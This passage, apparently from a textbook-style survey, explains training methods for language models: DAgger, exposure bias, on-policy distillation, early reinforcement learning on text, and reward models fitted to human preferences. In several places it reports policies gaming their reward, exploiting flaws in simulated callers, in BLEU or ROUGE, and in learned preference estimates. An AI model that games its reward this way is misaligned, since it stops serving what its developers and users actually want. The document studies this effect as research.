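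The result also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$ and the loss function to be strongly convex, which the loss of a deep neural network is not. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ is also defined differently, as the error of the best single policy on the situations that the learners got into over $N$ rounds. Matching the expert may be harder in those situations than on the expert's own trajectories, so the same 0.1% is not guaranteed.

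In the kart game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., its policy travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. DAgger requires the expert's time, since each lap of the kart game produced about 1,000 images for which the expert had to choose a steering direction.

Later theory is more favorable to plain cloning. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead examines how performance depends on the number of demonstrations when the policy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. The analysis compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. If the total reward has a fixed maximum regardless of task length, as when each answer gets a single score, the number of demonstrations needed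 does not have to grow with length. With a reward at every step and an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the reward lost relative to the expert grows linearly with length. For experts that vary their actions, as writers do, this gap can again grow quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable.

The result assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy and uses the same weights at every step. In tests on the simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not increase with the task's length, and a simplified test on text gave similar though less clear results. Foster and colleagues still expect asking an expert during training to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

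### From handwriting to scheduled sampling

Some of these ideas came from language-like problems. Structured prediction is the task of producing an output with many interdependent parts, such as the letters of a word. In 2009 Daumé, Langford and Marcu published SEARN, which treats the task as a series of choices and trains a policy on the situations that its own earlier choices create. Researchers call this approach learning to search. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), SEARN differs from DAgger mainly in that it trains only on the current round's data and then combines the policies from each round, while DAgger trains one policy on all the data collected so far.

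Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on reading handwritten words from left to right. A program that recognized each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%. Training it with DAgger, which used the program's own previous guesses, raised it to 85.5%. They called structured prediction a degenerate form of imitation learning, since the only "physics" is that each output becomes part of the next input. A language model's outputs also become part of its next input when it writes an answer.

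Labeling was easy in this experiment because the correct next letter is the same whatever the program guessed before. In open-ended text, the correct next word depends on what the model has already written. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, did not account for this. At the start of training, the model sees only the correct preceding words. As training continues, the method replaces more and more of them with words sampled from the model, but the target remains the next word of the recorded sentence.

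Suppose the recording is "The meeting starts on Monday morning", and after "starts" the model draws "Monday" instead of "on". The next recorded word is "Monday", so the program trains the model to write "The meeting starts Monday Monday". An expert in DAgger would have said "morning", but scheduled sampling copied only DAgger's second step and had no expert for the third. In the extreme case, where all the preceding words come from the model and bear no relation to the recording, the model does best by ignoring them and predicting the most common word at that position.

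The problem it was meant to solve is usually called "exposure bias", a name Ranzato and colleagues introduced at about the same time for the mismatch between training a model on human text and having it continue its own text. As a remedy, they proposed training on a score for the whole sequence.

### How serious is exposure bias?

Arora and colleagues tried to measure the accumulation directly. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from Wikipedia and had the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million weights, continue each one to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, to approximate the true distribution of human text. The total error grew faster than linearly with length. It exceeded the level expected without accumulation by 39% with ordinary sampling and by 61% when the model always chose the most probable token. The usual next-token loss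 does not measure this excess because it only tests predictions that follow human-written text.

This is good evidence that errors accumulate, but the effect was small compared with the worst case, in which the total for a text of this length would be hundreds of times higher. The measurement also relied on another small model, whose probabilities are least reliable on the odd text that drifting produces. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had earlier found only a limited loss of quality when models continued their own text, and the loss did not increase with the length of that text. The models tended to recover from a flawed beginning. By contrast, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) examined a model trained on images and text to imitate a larger one, using 1,000 examples with answers of over 100 tokens. The imitator's accumulated divergence from the larger model was greater when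 it continued its own text than when it was given the reference text, and the gap widened with length.

Yann LeCun made a stronger claim in 2023. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula assumes independent errors, whereas a language model can look back at everything it has written. In practice, reasoning models routinely solve problems with answers of 10,000 tokens or more, so either their rate of errors that ruin the answer is far below 0.1% per token, or they notice and correct many of their mistakes. In DAgger's bound, $u$ is often small for text because, unlike a kart that has left the track, a writer can say that the last step was wrong and redo it.

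### On-policy distillation

DAgger needs an expert who can judge situations that the learner got into. For text, that expert can be a stronger language model. In on-policy distillation, a model called the student writes an answer, and another model, the teacher, scores every token of it. Agarwal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues developed the method for language models in 2023. Its usual objective is to minimize the KL divergence between student and teacher on text that the student wrote:

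$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

In the simplest version, the program uses $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ as the advantage of each token and applies an ordinary policy gradient update. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.01, the advantage is −3.9, and the update makes the token less likely. If the student assigns it 0.3 and the teacher assigns it 0.9, the advantage is +1.1.

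Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding text. A single reward for the whole answer would have penalized every token equally.

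Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration and keeps its central idea, which is that an expert shows the learner what to do in situations the learner got into itself. The largest change is that getting the expert's feedback takes far less work. A person has to consider each image from a kart race separately, but a teacher language model can read a finished answer in one pass and return its probabilities for every position, so a 10,000-token answer gets 10,000 judgments without human work. The teacher also gives probabilities across the possible next tokens, while DAgger's expert gives a single action.

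On-policy distillation drops other parts of DAgger. DAgger keeps all its old data, while on-policy distillation normally trains on fresh text from the current student. DAgger's expert also supplies the right action even if the learner would never have tried it. The simplest form of on-policy distillation scores only the tokens that the student chose, so it cannot reinforce a good continuation that the student never produces. This is one reason developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. *Miles v0.1* (2026) mentions another practical limit, which is that the teacher has to divide text into the same tokens as the student. As in DAgger, the expert also has to be able to recover from a bad position, because a teacher that continues a mistaken argument doesn't help the student escape it.

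The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the method with reinforcement learning, using the 2024 AIME as the test. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-weight model, which had already learned from a teacher model's answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | Not reported |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
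| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the computing time, not counting the time used to make the teacher. The Qwen team also took the last column of scores as evidence that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve, as Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary distillation. This evidence is weak, because the AIME has only 30 problems a year and the difference is a single problem.

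Thinking Machines Lab obtained similar savings in a smaller experiment. Supervised training on 400,000 prompts brought a Qwen3 model to 60% on the same test. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier progress, the company estimated that supervised training would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if they had to be generated.

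### Merging specialists into one model

In 2026, developers began to use on-policy distillation mainly to combine several specialist models into one. Reinforcement learning in one field, such as programming, tends to damage what a model learned in another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to avoid this. The developers first fine-tune one general model. They then make several copies and train each with reinforcement learning in a single field. Finally, the general model answers prompts from all the fields, and the specialist for each prompt's field scores the answer token by token. By default, the developers add an advantage based on whether the answer was correct, so the general model can surpass the specialists.

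MiMo-V2-Flash came close to its specialist teachers in most fields. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the mathematics teacher. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, compared with 74.2% for the teacher. The gap was larger on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, where the model scored 45.4% and the teacher 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell by almost four points.

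Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the alternatives in *MOPD*, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. On a scale where 0 is the starting model's level and 1 is the specialists' level, MOPD scored 0.94. Reinforcement learning on all three fields together scored 0.88, and training on one field after another scored 0.78. The best method of directly combining the specialists' weights scored 0.86, and supervised training on the specialists' answers scored 0.82. The teachers' scoring added almost no time because it ran while the student was writing other answers.

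Other developers adopted the method quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced its predecessor's stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with distillation from more than ten specialists. It compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the chosen token made training noisy and often unstable. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists by sending each prompt to only one of them, so adding teachers doesn't add scoring. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses more than ten specialists, and Lambert (2026) includes OpenAI's latest GPT models among the adopters in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers are usually no larger than the student, because they are copies of the same model with extra training in one field.

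Many of these reports justify the expense by citing exposure bias, the problem that a student trained only on its teachers' answers never practices recovering from its own mistakes. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They merged specialists into four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, comparing MOPD, supervised training on the specialists' successful answers, and two intermediate methods. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The learning rate alone could change the result of supervised training by up to 11 points.

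All the methods reached nearly the same accuracy in the specialists' fields. This was true even on a set of tasks where the model acts over many turns in a simulated household, a web shop and a database, and where accumulating errors should do the most harm. Training with MOPD took 15 to 23 times as much computing time as supervised training. When Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons using better-tuned supervised training, the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank substantially in all four.

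This is the best evidence so far that exposure bias is a modest problem for language models that learn from good, carefully filtered answers. It also casts doubt on the low score for supervised training in Ma and colleagues' comparison, though their model was almost four times as large as the largest one here. On-policy training kept one advantage in the 8-billion-weight model, where supervised training lowered scores on tests outside the specialists' fields by two to three points and MOPD changed them by less than one point. Developers remain divided. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the Chinese model Step 3.5 Flash both use supervised training on the specialists' answers.

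## Early attempts to train text generators on a score

Researchers began applying reinforcement learning to language about two decades before ChatGPT, starting with telephone systems that answered callers' questions. The algorithm in these systems chose among a few kinds of reply that engineers had written in advance, rather than choosing the words itself.

### Telephone systems as decision processes

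In the late 1990s, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini described a conversation between a person and a computer as a Markov decision process. The state summarizes the conversation so far, an action is the system's next move, such as asking a question or searching a database, and the reward measures how well the conversation went. They used simulated callers, and their system could make absurd moves, such as saying goodbye at the start.

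Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on real callers. Their system, NJFun, suggested things to do in New Jersey based on the activity, place and time of day the caller wanted. The researchers fixed all the obvious moves by hand and let the algorithm choose whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to confirm the speech recognizer's result with the caller or move on.

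The state consisted of seven features, including which of the three facts the system was asking for, how confident the recognizer was, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This gave 62 possible states. The system had a choice in 42 of them, always between two actions, which still allowed $2^{42}$ policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

To collect data, the researchers had 54 AT&T employees make 311 calls to a version of the system that chose between the two actions at random. They estimated the transition rule by counting how often each action led from each state to each other state. Each call ended with a reward of 1 if the system had searched for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. The researchers then computed the Q-values by repeatedly applying the equation behind Q-learning to this estimated model, and chose the action with the higher Q-value in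 each state. Under the learned policy, the system opened with a broad question, asked narrower ones if it had to repeat itself, and confirmed answers mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low.

When 21 other employees tried this policy, the share of successful calls rose from 52% to 64%. The evidence is suggestive but not strong (p = 0.059), and the callers' own ratings did not change significantly. The benefit came after callers had some practice. Success rose from 46% to 69% on each person's third to sixth calls but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that could be due to chance.

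Singh and colleagues considered using the whole transcript as the state and called this "obvious but impractical", because no two calls would be alike, so the counts would be useless. A modern language model can use the whole transcript because a pretrained network responds similarly to similar texts and does not have to learn about each transcript separately.

### Misheard words and simulated callers

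*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that speech recognizers of the time got 15% to 30% of words wrong in noisy places. A system that treats the recognizer's best guess as fact can spend the rest of the call on the wrong request. Young's group at Cambridge and others therefore modeled dialogue as a partially observed process, in which the caller's goal is hidden and the system keeps a probability for each possible goal.

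Suppose a caller is equally likely to want a restaurant in the north or the south of a town, and the recognizer is right 70% of the time. If it outputs "north", the probability that the caller wants the north rises to 70%. If the caller repeats the request and it outputs "north" again, the probability rises to 84%, assuming the errors are independent. The policy then chooses an action based on these probabilities, for example asking for confirmation at 70% but not at 84%.

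Even a moderately sized dialogue system could have more than 10 billion states, so researchers compressed the probabilities of those states into a summary of 5 to 25 features. The system then chose among 20 to 30 possible actions. A system with only five features and ten actions still needed about 100,000 practice dialogues. A typical reward was 20 points for success minus the length of the dialogue.

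Few people will talk to a half-trained system as many times as training requires, so researchers built simulated callers. Young and colleagues warn that policies were extremely good at exploiting inconsistencies in the simulator, which produced high scores in training and poor results with real people. Roboticists have the same problem with simulated physics. In a simulated tourist service, the learned policy was no better than a conventional hand-written system when speech recognition was accurate, but its performance fell much less as recognition errors increased.

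These methods were of little use for generating text, because the policy only chose an action, such as "confirm the type of food", and a separate component produced the sentence.

### MIXER

By 2015, neural networks could translate and summarize by writing one word at a time, so reinforcement learning could treat each next word as an action. Besides exposure bias, researchers had another reason to try it: they trained these networks on the next-token loss but judged them by other scores. The most common score for translation is BLEU, which measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Ordinary training cannot optimize BLEU directly because a tiny change in the weights usually changes neither the chosen words nor the score. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it needs only the value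 of the reward, not its derivative.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, first tried REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm from 1992. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a network that began with random weights never learned anything in a reasonable time. Their solution, MIXER, starts from a trained network and introduces reinforcement learning gradually:

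1. The program trains the network on human-written sentences with the next-token loss. One such network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 words instead of 10,000.
2. It keeps this loss for all but the last two or three words of each sentence. The network writes those words itself, the program scores the complete sentence, and a policy gradient update adjusts the probabilities of the words the network chose.
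3. After several passes through the data, the network's part grows by another two or three words.
4. This continues until the network writes the whole sentence and the next-token loss is gone.

The baseline came from a linear regression that predicted the final score from the network's internal state at each word. The table compares MIXER with next-token training and scheduled sampling. ROUGE-2, the score for headlines, is the share of two-word sequences in the human-written headline that also appear in the output.

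| Task and score | Next-token loss | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task, but some results are stronger evidence for training on a reward than others. In translation, scheduled sampling achieved four-fifths of MIXER's improvement without any reward, so most of the gain may have come from practice with the network's own output. Headline generation is better evidence, since scheduled sampling made the headlines worse. But the result there depended heavily on which score was used as the reward. Training on BLEU improved both BLEU and ROUGE-2. Training on ROUGE-2 made the network better at ROUGE-2 but not at headlines in general, since BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80.

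### Self-critical training

MIXER needed a schedule and a learned baseline. Self-critical sequence training, which researchers at IBM introduced for image captions in 2016, needed neither, although it also started from a network trained on human captions. The network writes two captions for each image. It samples the first at random from its probabilities and writes the second greedily, always taking the most probable word, as it would in normal use. The greedy caption's score is the baseline:

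$$A = r(y^{\text{sampled}}) - r(y^{\text{greedy}})$$

If the greedy caption scores 0.9 and the sampled one 1.1, the advantage of every word in the sampled caption is +0.2. If the sampled caption scores 0.6, the advantage is −0.3. Training therefore makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy one, whose score serves as the baseline and rises as the network improves. The method raised the best result on the standard captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7 on CIDEr, a score that measures agreement with several human captions and gives more weight to informative phrases.

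Self-critical training became the usual way to train captioning systems. Ruotian Luo's *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) kept the method but changed the baseline to the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image, which made the updates less noisy. GRPO similarly compares each answer's score with the average score for its prompt.

### Google's translation system

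In 2016 Google tried reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, as an optional last step in training the network for its new translation service. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the reward, called GLEU, which is a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with a human translation. It divides this count once by the total number of such sequences in the output and once by the total number in the human translation, then takes the smaller result.

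Suppose the human translation is "The train leaves at nine tomorrow morning", which contains 22 sequences of one to four words. The output "The train leaves at five tomorrow morning" shares 13 of them and scores 0.59. "Tomorrow morning the train departs at nine" shares 9 and scores 0.41. The first output receives the higher reward even though it gives the wrong time and the second is correct.

For each sentence, the program subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations. It also kept the next-token objective in the mix to stabilize training:

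$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{O}_{\text{next token}} + \mathcal{O}_{\text{reward}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017$$

On the English–French development set, used for tuning, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 when the system simply searched for the most probable translation. Google's engineers also tried a simpler remedy, adjusting the search to favor longer translations that covered the whole source sentence. This alone raised the original network's score to 31.4. The best score with both methods was 32.2. Reinforcement learning added only 0.8 points to a well-tuned search because part of what it had taught the network was to omit less of the source sentence.

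*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports in its abstract that reinforcement learning raised BLEU scores, but human evaluators did not find the translations better. This result became the standard argument against training on BLEU. The algorithm had succeeded in optimizing the score, but the score was a poor guide to what readers wanted, at least for differences of this size between good translations.

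In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared baselines and ways of distributing the reward over a sentence. They set a record on a Chinese–English benchmark, though they described training as unstable. However, the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the gains as isolated and hard to repeat with newer networks, especially those also trained with back-translation. In back-translation, a program creates extra training pairs by translating text from the target language back into the source language.

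### Did the reward matter at all?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the gains came from the reward. They first proved that minimum risk training, one of the most common methods in the field, does not maximize the expected reward. The method samples a few translations, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and raises the average score weighted by these probabilities. A translation's probability therefore counts twice, in the sampling and in the weighting, so rare good translations get too little credit. In the simplest version of the method, with two samples, the update when one translation is 99 times as likely as the other is about 25 times too weak, relative to the update when both are equally likely.

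REINFORCE follows the right gradient, but Choshen and colleagues found that it would take too long to converge in practice. As in the 7 × 8 example, unlikely answers get tiny average updates. If a single choice depends on one log-odds weight and the right token gets a reward of 1, REINFORCE needs about 76 times as many average updates to raise that token's probability to 50% from 0.1% as from 10%. Supervised training needs only about 2.6 times as many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning probably helps only when the pretrained network is already close to the correct translation.

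They suspected that BLEU improved because training mostly sharpened the network's probabilities, making likely words even more likely regardless of the reward. To test this, they gave every translation a reward of 1 instead of its BLEU score, and BLEU improved by a comparable amount.

This is surprising because a constant reward has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none. But each update uses only a few samples, and whatever the network happens to generate becomes more likely. It then generates that text more often, and over many updates the probabilities tend to drift toward the extremes. A sharper distribution can raise BLEU if the favored words are mostly right, as they are in a good translation system.

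*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the tests in more settings, including networks that had to adapt to a new kind of text, and found evidence against the claim that sharpening explains the gains. The results depended heavily on how varied the sampled translations were and on the scale of the rewards. Both matter for the dispute because BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline, even a bad translation becomes more likely when the network samples it. The constant-reward experiment shows that an improvement in BLEU does not prove that a network learned from the reward, but it does not rule out that some networks do.

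A second response was to change the reward. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings of a translation. Training on BLEURT greatly improved the BLEURT score, while training on BLEU gave only a limited gain. Human evaluators also found that the BLEURT-trained systems conveyed more of the source's meaning. The Google experiment had shown no such improvement in human evaluation, which suggests that BLEU had been a large part of the problem.

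### A benchmark for reinforcement learning on text

Ramamurthy and colleagues addressed the period's doubts about using reinforcement learning for language in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022). They named two main obstacles: training was unstable because a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and the field had no shared software or benchmarks for comparing methods.

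"Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?" introduced a software library, RL4LMs, and a benchmark, GRUE, with six tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, writing a sentence from a list of concepts, summarizing news, describing tables, translating, and answering questions about stories. For each task, an automatic measure of human preferences provided the reward. The paper also proposed an algorithm, NLPO, to handle the large number of tokens a policy can choose from. NLPO is a version of PPO that restricts the policy at each step to plausible tokens, as determined by an older copy of the policy that is refreshed at intervals.

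Reinforcement learning generally matched human preferences better than supervised training did, in both automatic scores and human ratings, and NLPO was more stable than PPO and scored higher. These results gave qualified support for using reinforcement learning on language tasks, since the models tested were tiny by today's standards. Most later developers kept PPO or moved to GRPO. They did not need NLPO's restriction on the choice of tokens, because a strong pretrained model already gives nearly all its probability to a few plausible tokens.

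### The early objections today

By the time ChatGPT appeared, pretrained models were much stronger, and developers had begun to use rewards fitted to human preferences. Programs that check answers later became a major source of reward. Some of the old objections have held up better than others.

Reinforcement learning still needs a good starting point. In the experiment by Clay and colleagues, models that never produced the film quotation before training never learned it. Pretraining now provides that starting point for far more tasks. A 2015 translation network trained on about 150,000 sentence pairs could only translate, while a current model can solve many mathematics and programming problems at least occasionally before reinforcement learning begins.

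Sharpening is still a plausible explanation. Yue and colleagues found that trained models mostly become more reliable on problems they could already solve, which is close to what Choshen and colleagues suspected. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues ran a similar experiment to the constant-reward one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, so the effect depends on habits that a particular model already has. A gain on one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence for a new reward or algorithm unless the researchers also try a meaningless reward. But sharpening can't explain everything, since Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned steps that were absent from their pretraining data.

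The complaint that gains disappear with stronger models has proved the least accurate. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's AIME accuracy by more than 12 points, even though the model had already learned from a stronger one. Greater computing power helped, as did tasks with more room for improvement than translation. Translation networks were already good in 2019, and BLEU scores differed little between good translations and better ones.

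Whether the problem Google had with BLEU arises depends on the task. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, a higher score means more correct answers, as the developer intended, though the reasoning may still be unsound. No such check exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so the reward is still an estimate of what people would prefer. A policy can exploit errors in that estimate, much as the dialogue systems exploited their simulated callers.

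## Where the reward comes from

Control engineers usually write the reward by hand, often as a cost to minimize. The walking robot's reward is a typical example, computed from numbers the simulator already has. Such formulas are much harder to write for everyday tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a program would have to work out from the robot's sensors how well the job was going. A rough formula is risky, because the robot may learn to score well without doing what its designer wanted.

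One alternative is to show the robot what to do. The robot can then copy the demonstrations, or a program can infer a reward from them (inverse reinforcement learning). People can't easily demonstrate how a machine with many joints and a non-human body should move, but they can often tell which of two attempts was better.

### Robots that learned from ratings and rankings

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) replaced the reward function with feedback from a person. In their system, TAMER, a trainer watched a program play a game and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program fitted a model of this feedback and took whichever action it expected the trainer to like most. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER did not add up future feedback, because a trainer who disapproves of a move has already considered where it will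 lead, and so has done much of the credit assignment.

Timing was harder because the program could act faster than a person can respond. In Mountain Car, a test problem in which a car rocks back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill, the program acted about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER therefore divided the credit for each key press among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game their programs cleared an average of 66 lines. The best earlier result at that stage without a trainer was about 42 lines, from a program that soon got worse. Other programs without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Human feedback sped up learning but did not produce an especially good final policy. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to the Atari game Bowling, where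 all nine trainers' programs matched or beat the trainers' own average score after 15 minutes of training.

Learning from rankings has a separate history. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), one of those groups, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, tested the idea on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. They were motivated by swarm robotics, where an engineer may know what the whole swarm should do but not what to reward in each robot. The engineer cannot demonstrate the behavior either, but can still rank the swarm's attempts.

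In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The robot then updates its estimate of what the expert values and chooses a new policy to try. The estimate is a weighted sum of the time the robot spends in different situations, which a program identifies by grouping similar sensor and motor readings. In *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers chose each demonstration partly by how much the robot would learn from the expert's answer. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment.

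### Learning a reward from short clips

These methods suited small problems. Deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues' solution was to ask people about a tiny fraction of the experience and train a neural network to predict their answers. This network, the reward model, then supplied the reward for everything else. Three processes ran at the same time:

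1. The policy acted in the simulator, and a standard policy gradient algorithm (TRPO for the robots) trained it on the reward model's scores.
2. The program selected pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person picked the better clip, called it a tie, or said that the two could not be compared.
3. Supervised training fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

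The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $\hat r(s, a)$ for the predicted reward at one step, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of these rewards over two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the clips score 3 and 2, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. The person never gives a number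 or says which moment made a clip better, so the network has to infer this from what the preferred clips have in common.

People also sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, and a single mistake like this could badly distort the scores if left uncorrected. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which turns a prediction of $p$ into $0.9p + 0.05$. The 73% becomes 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

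The reward was the average of the normalized scores from an ensemble of several reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. The program selected the pairs on which the models disagreed most for people to compare, since those answers should be the most informative. This selection method was only approximate, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

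### What the comparisons taught

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the policy but could use to measure success. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. The researchers also used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its comparisons, the policies did slightly better than ones trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behavior that usually leads to success.

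Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less.

Trained on 5,500 human comparisons, the policies for most of the seven Atari games learned a good deal, but the one for Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the conventional algorithm used for comparison. A policy that drives at random rarely passes another car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress toward passing one.

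In the most famous result, which had no reward function to compare with, one of the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from another 800 comparisons. Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds on average, so even the longest experiments took about five hours of human time.

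Two further tests mattered for later work on language. In the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, even when the scores were exact. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had never seen such play, so it had not learned to give it a low score. Collecting new comparisons during training fixes this problem, just as DAgger corrects a cloned driving policy by collecting new labels.

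### From clips to text

Two years later, some of the same researchers applied the method to the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They asked people to choose among four texts at a time, so that each person had to read the prompt only once for all four. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to four options. If the texts score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the predicted probability of choosing the first is $e^2/(e^2 + e + e + 1)$, or 53%.

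The easier tasks were to continue a passage from a novel in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons for each task, labelers preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for cheerfulness. The researchers also trained a model on an automatic measure of positive tone, learned from Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human comparisons to this one 77% of the time, which is good evidence that the comparisons contributed information that the automatic measure lacked.

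Training the model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts took 60,000 comparisons. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped again. On Reddit posts, the paper's introduction reports that labelers preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one whose reward model had seen only the original GPT-2's summaries, but the results table gives 64%. Both figures favor collecting comparisons during training, though the researchers warn that differences between training runs were large.

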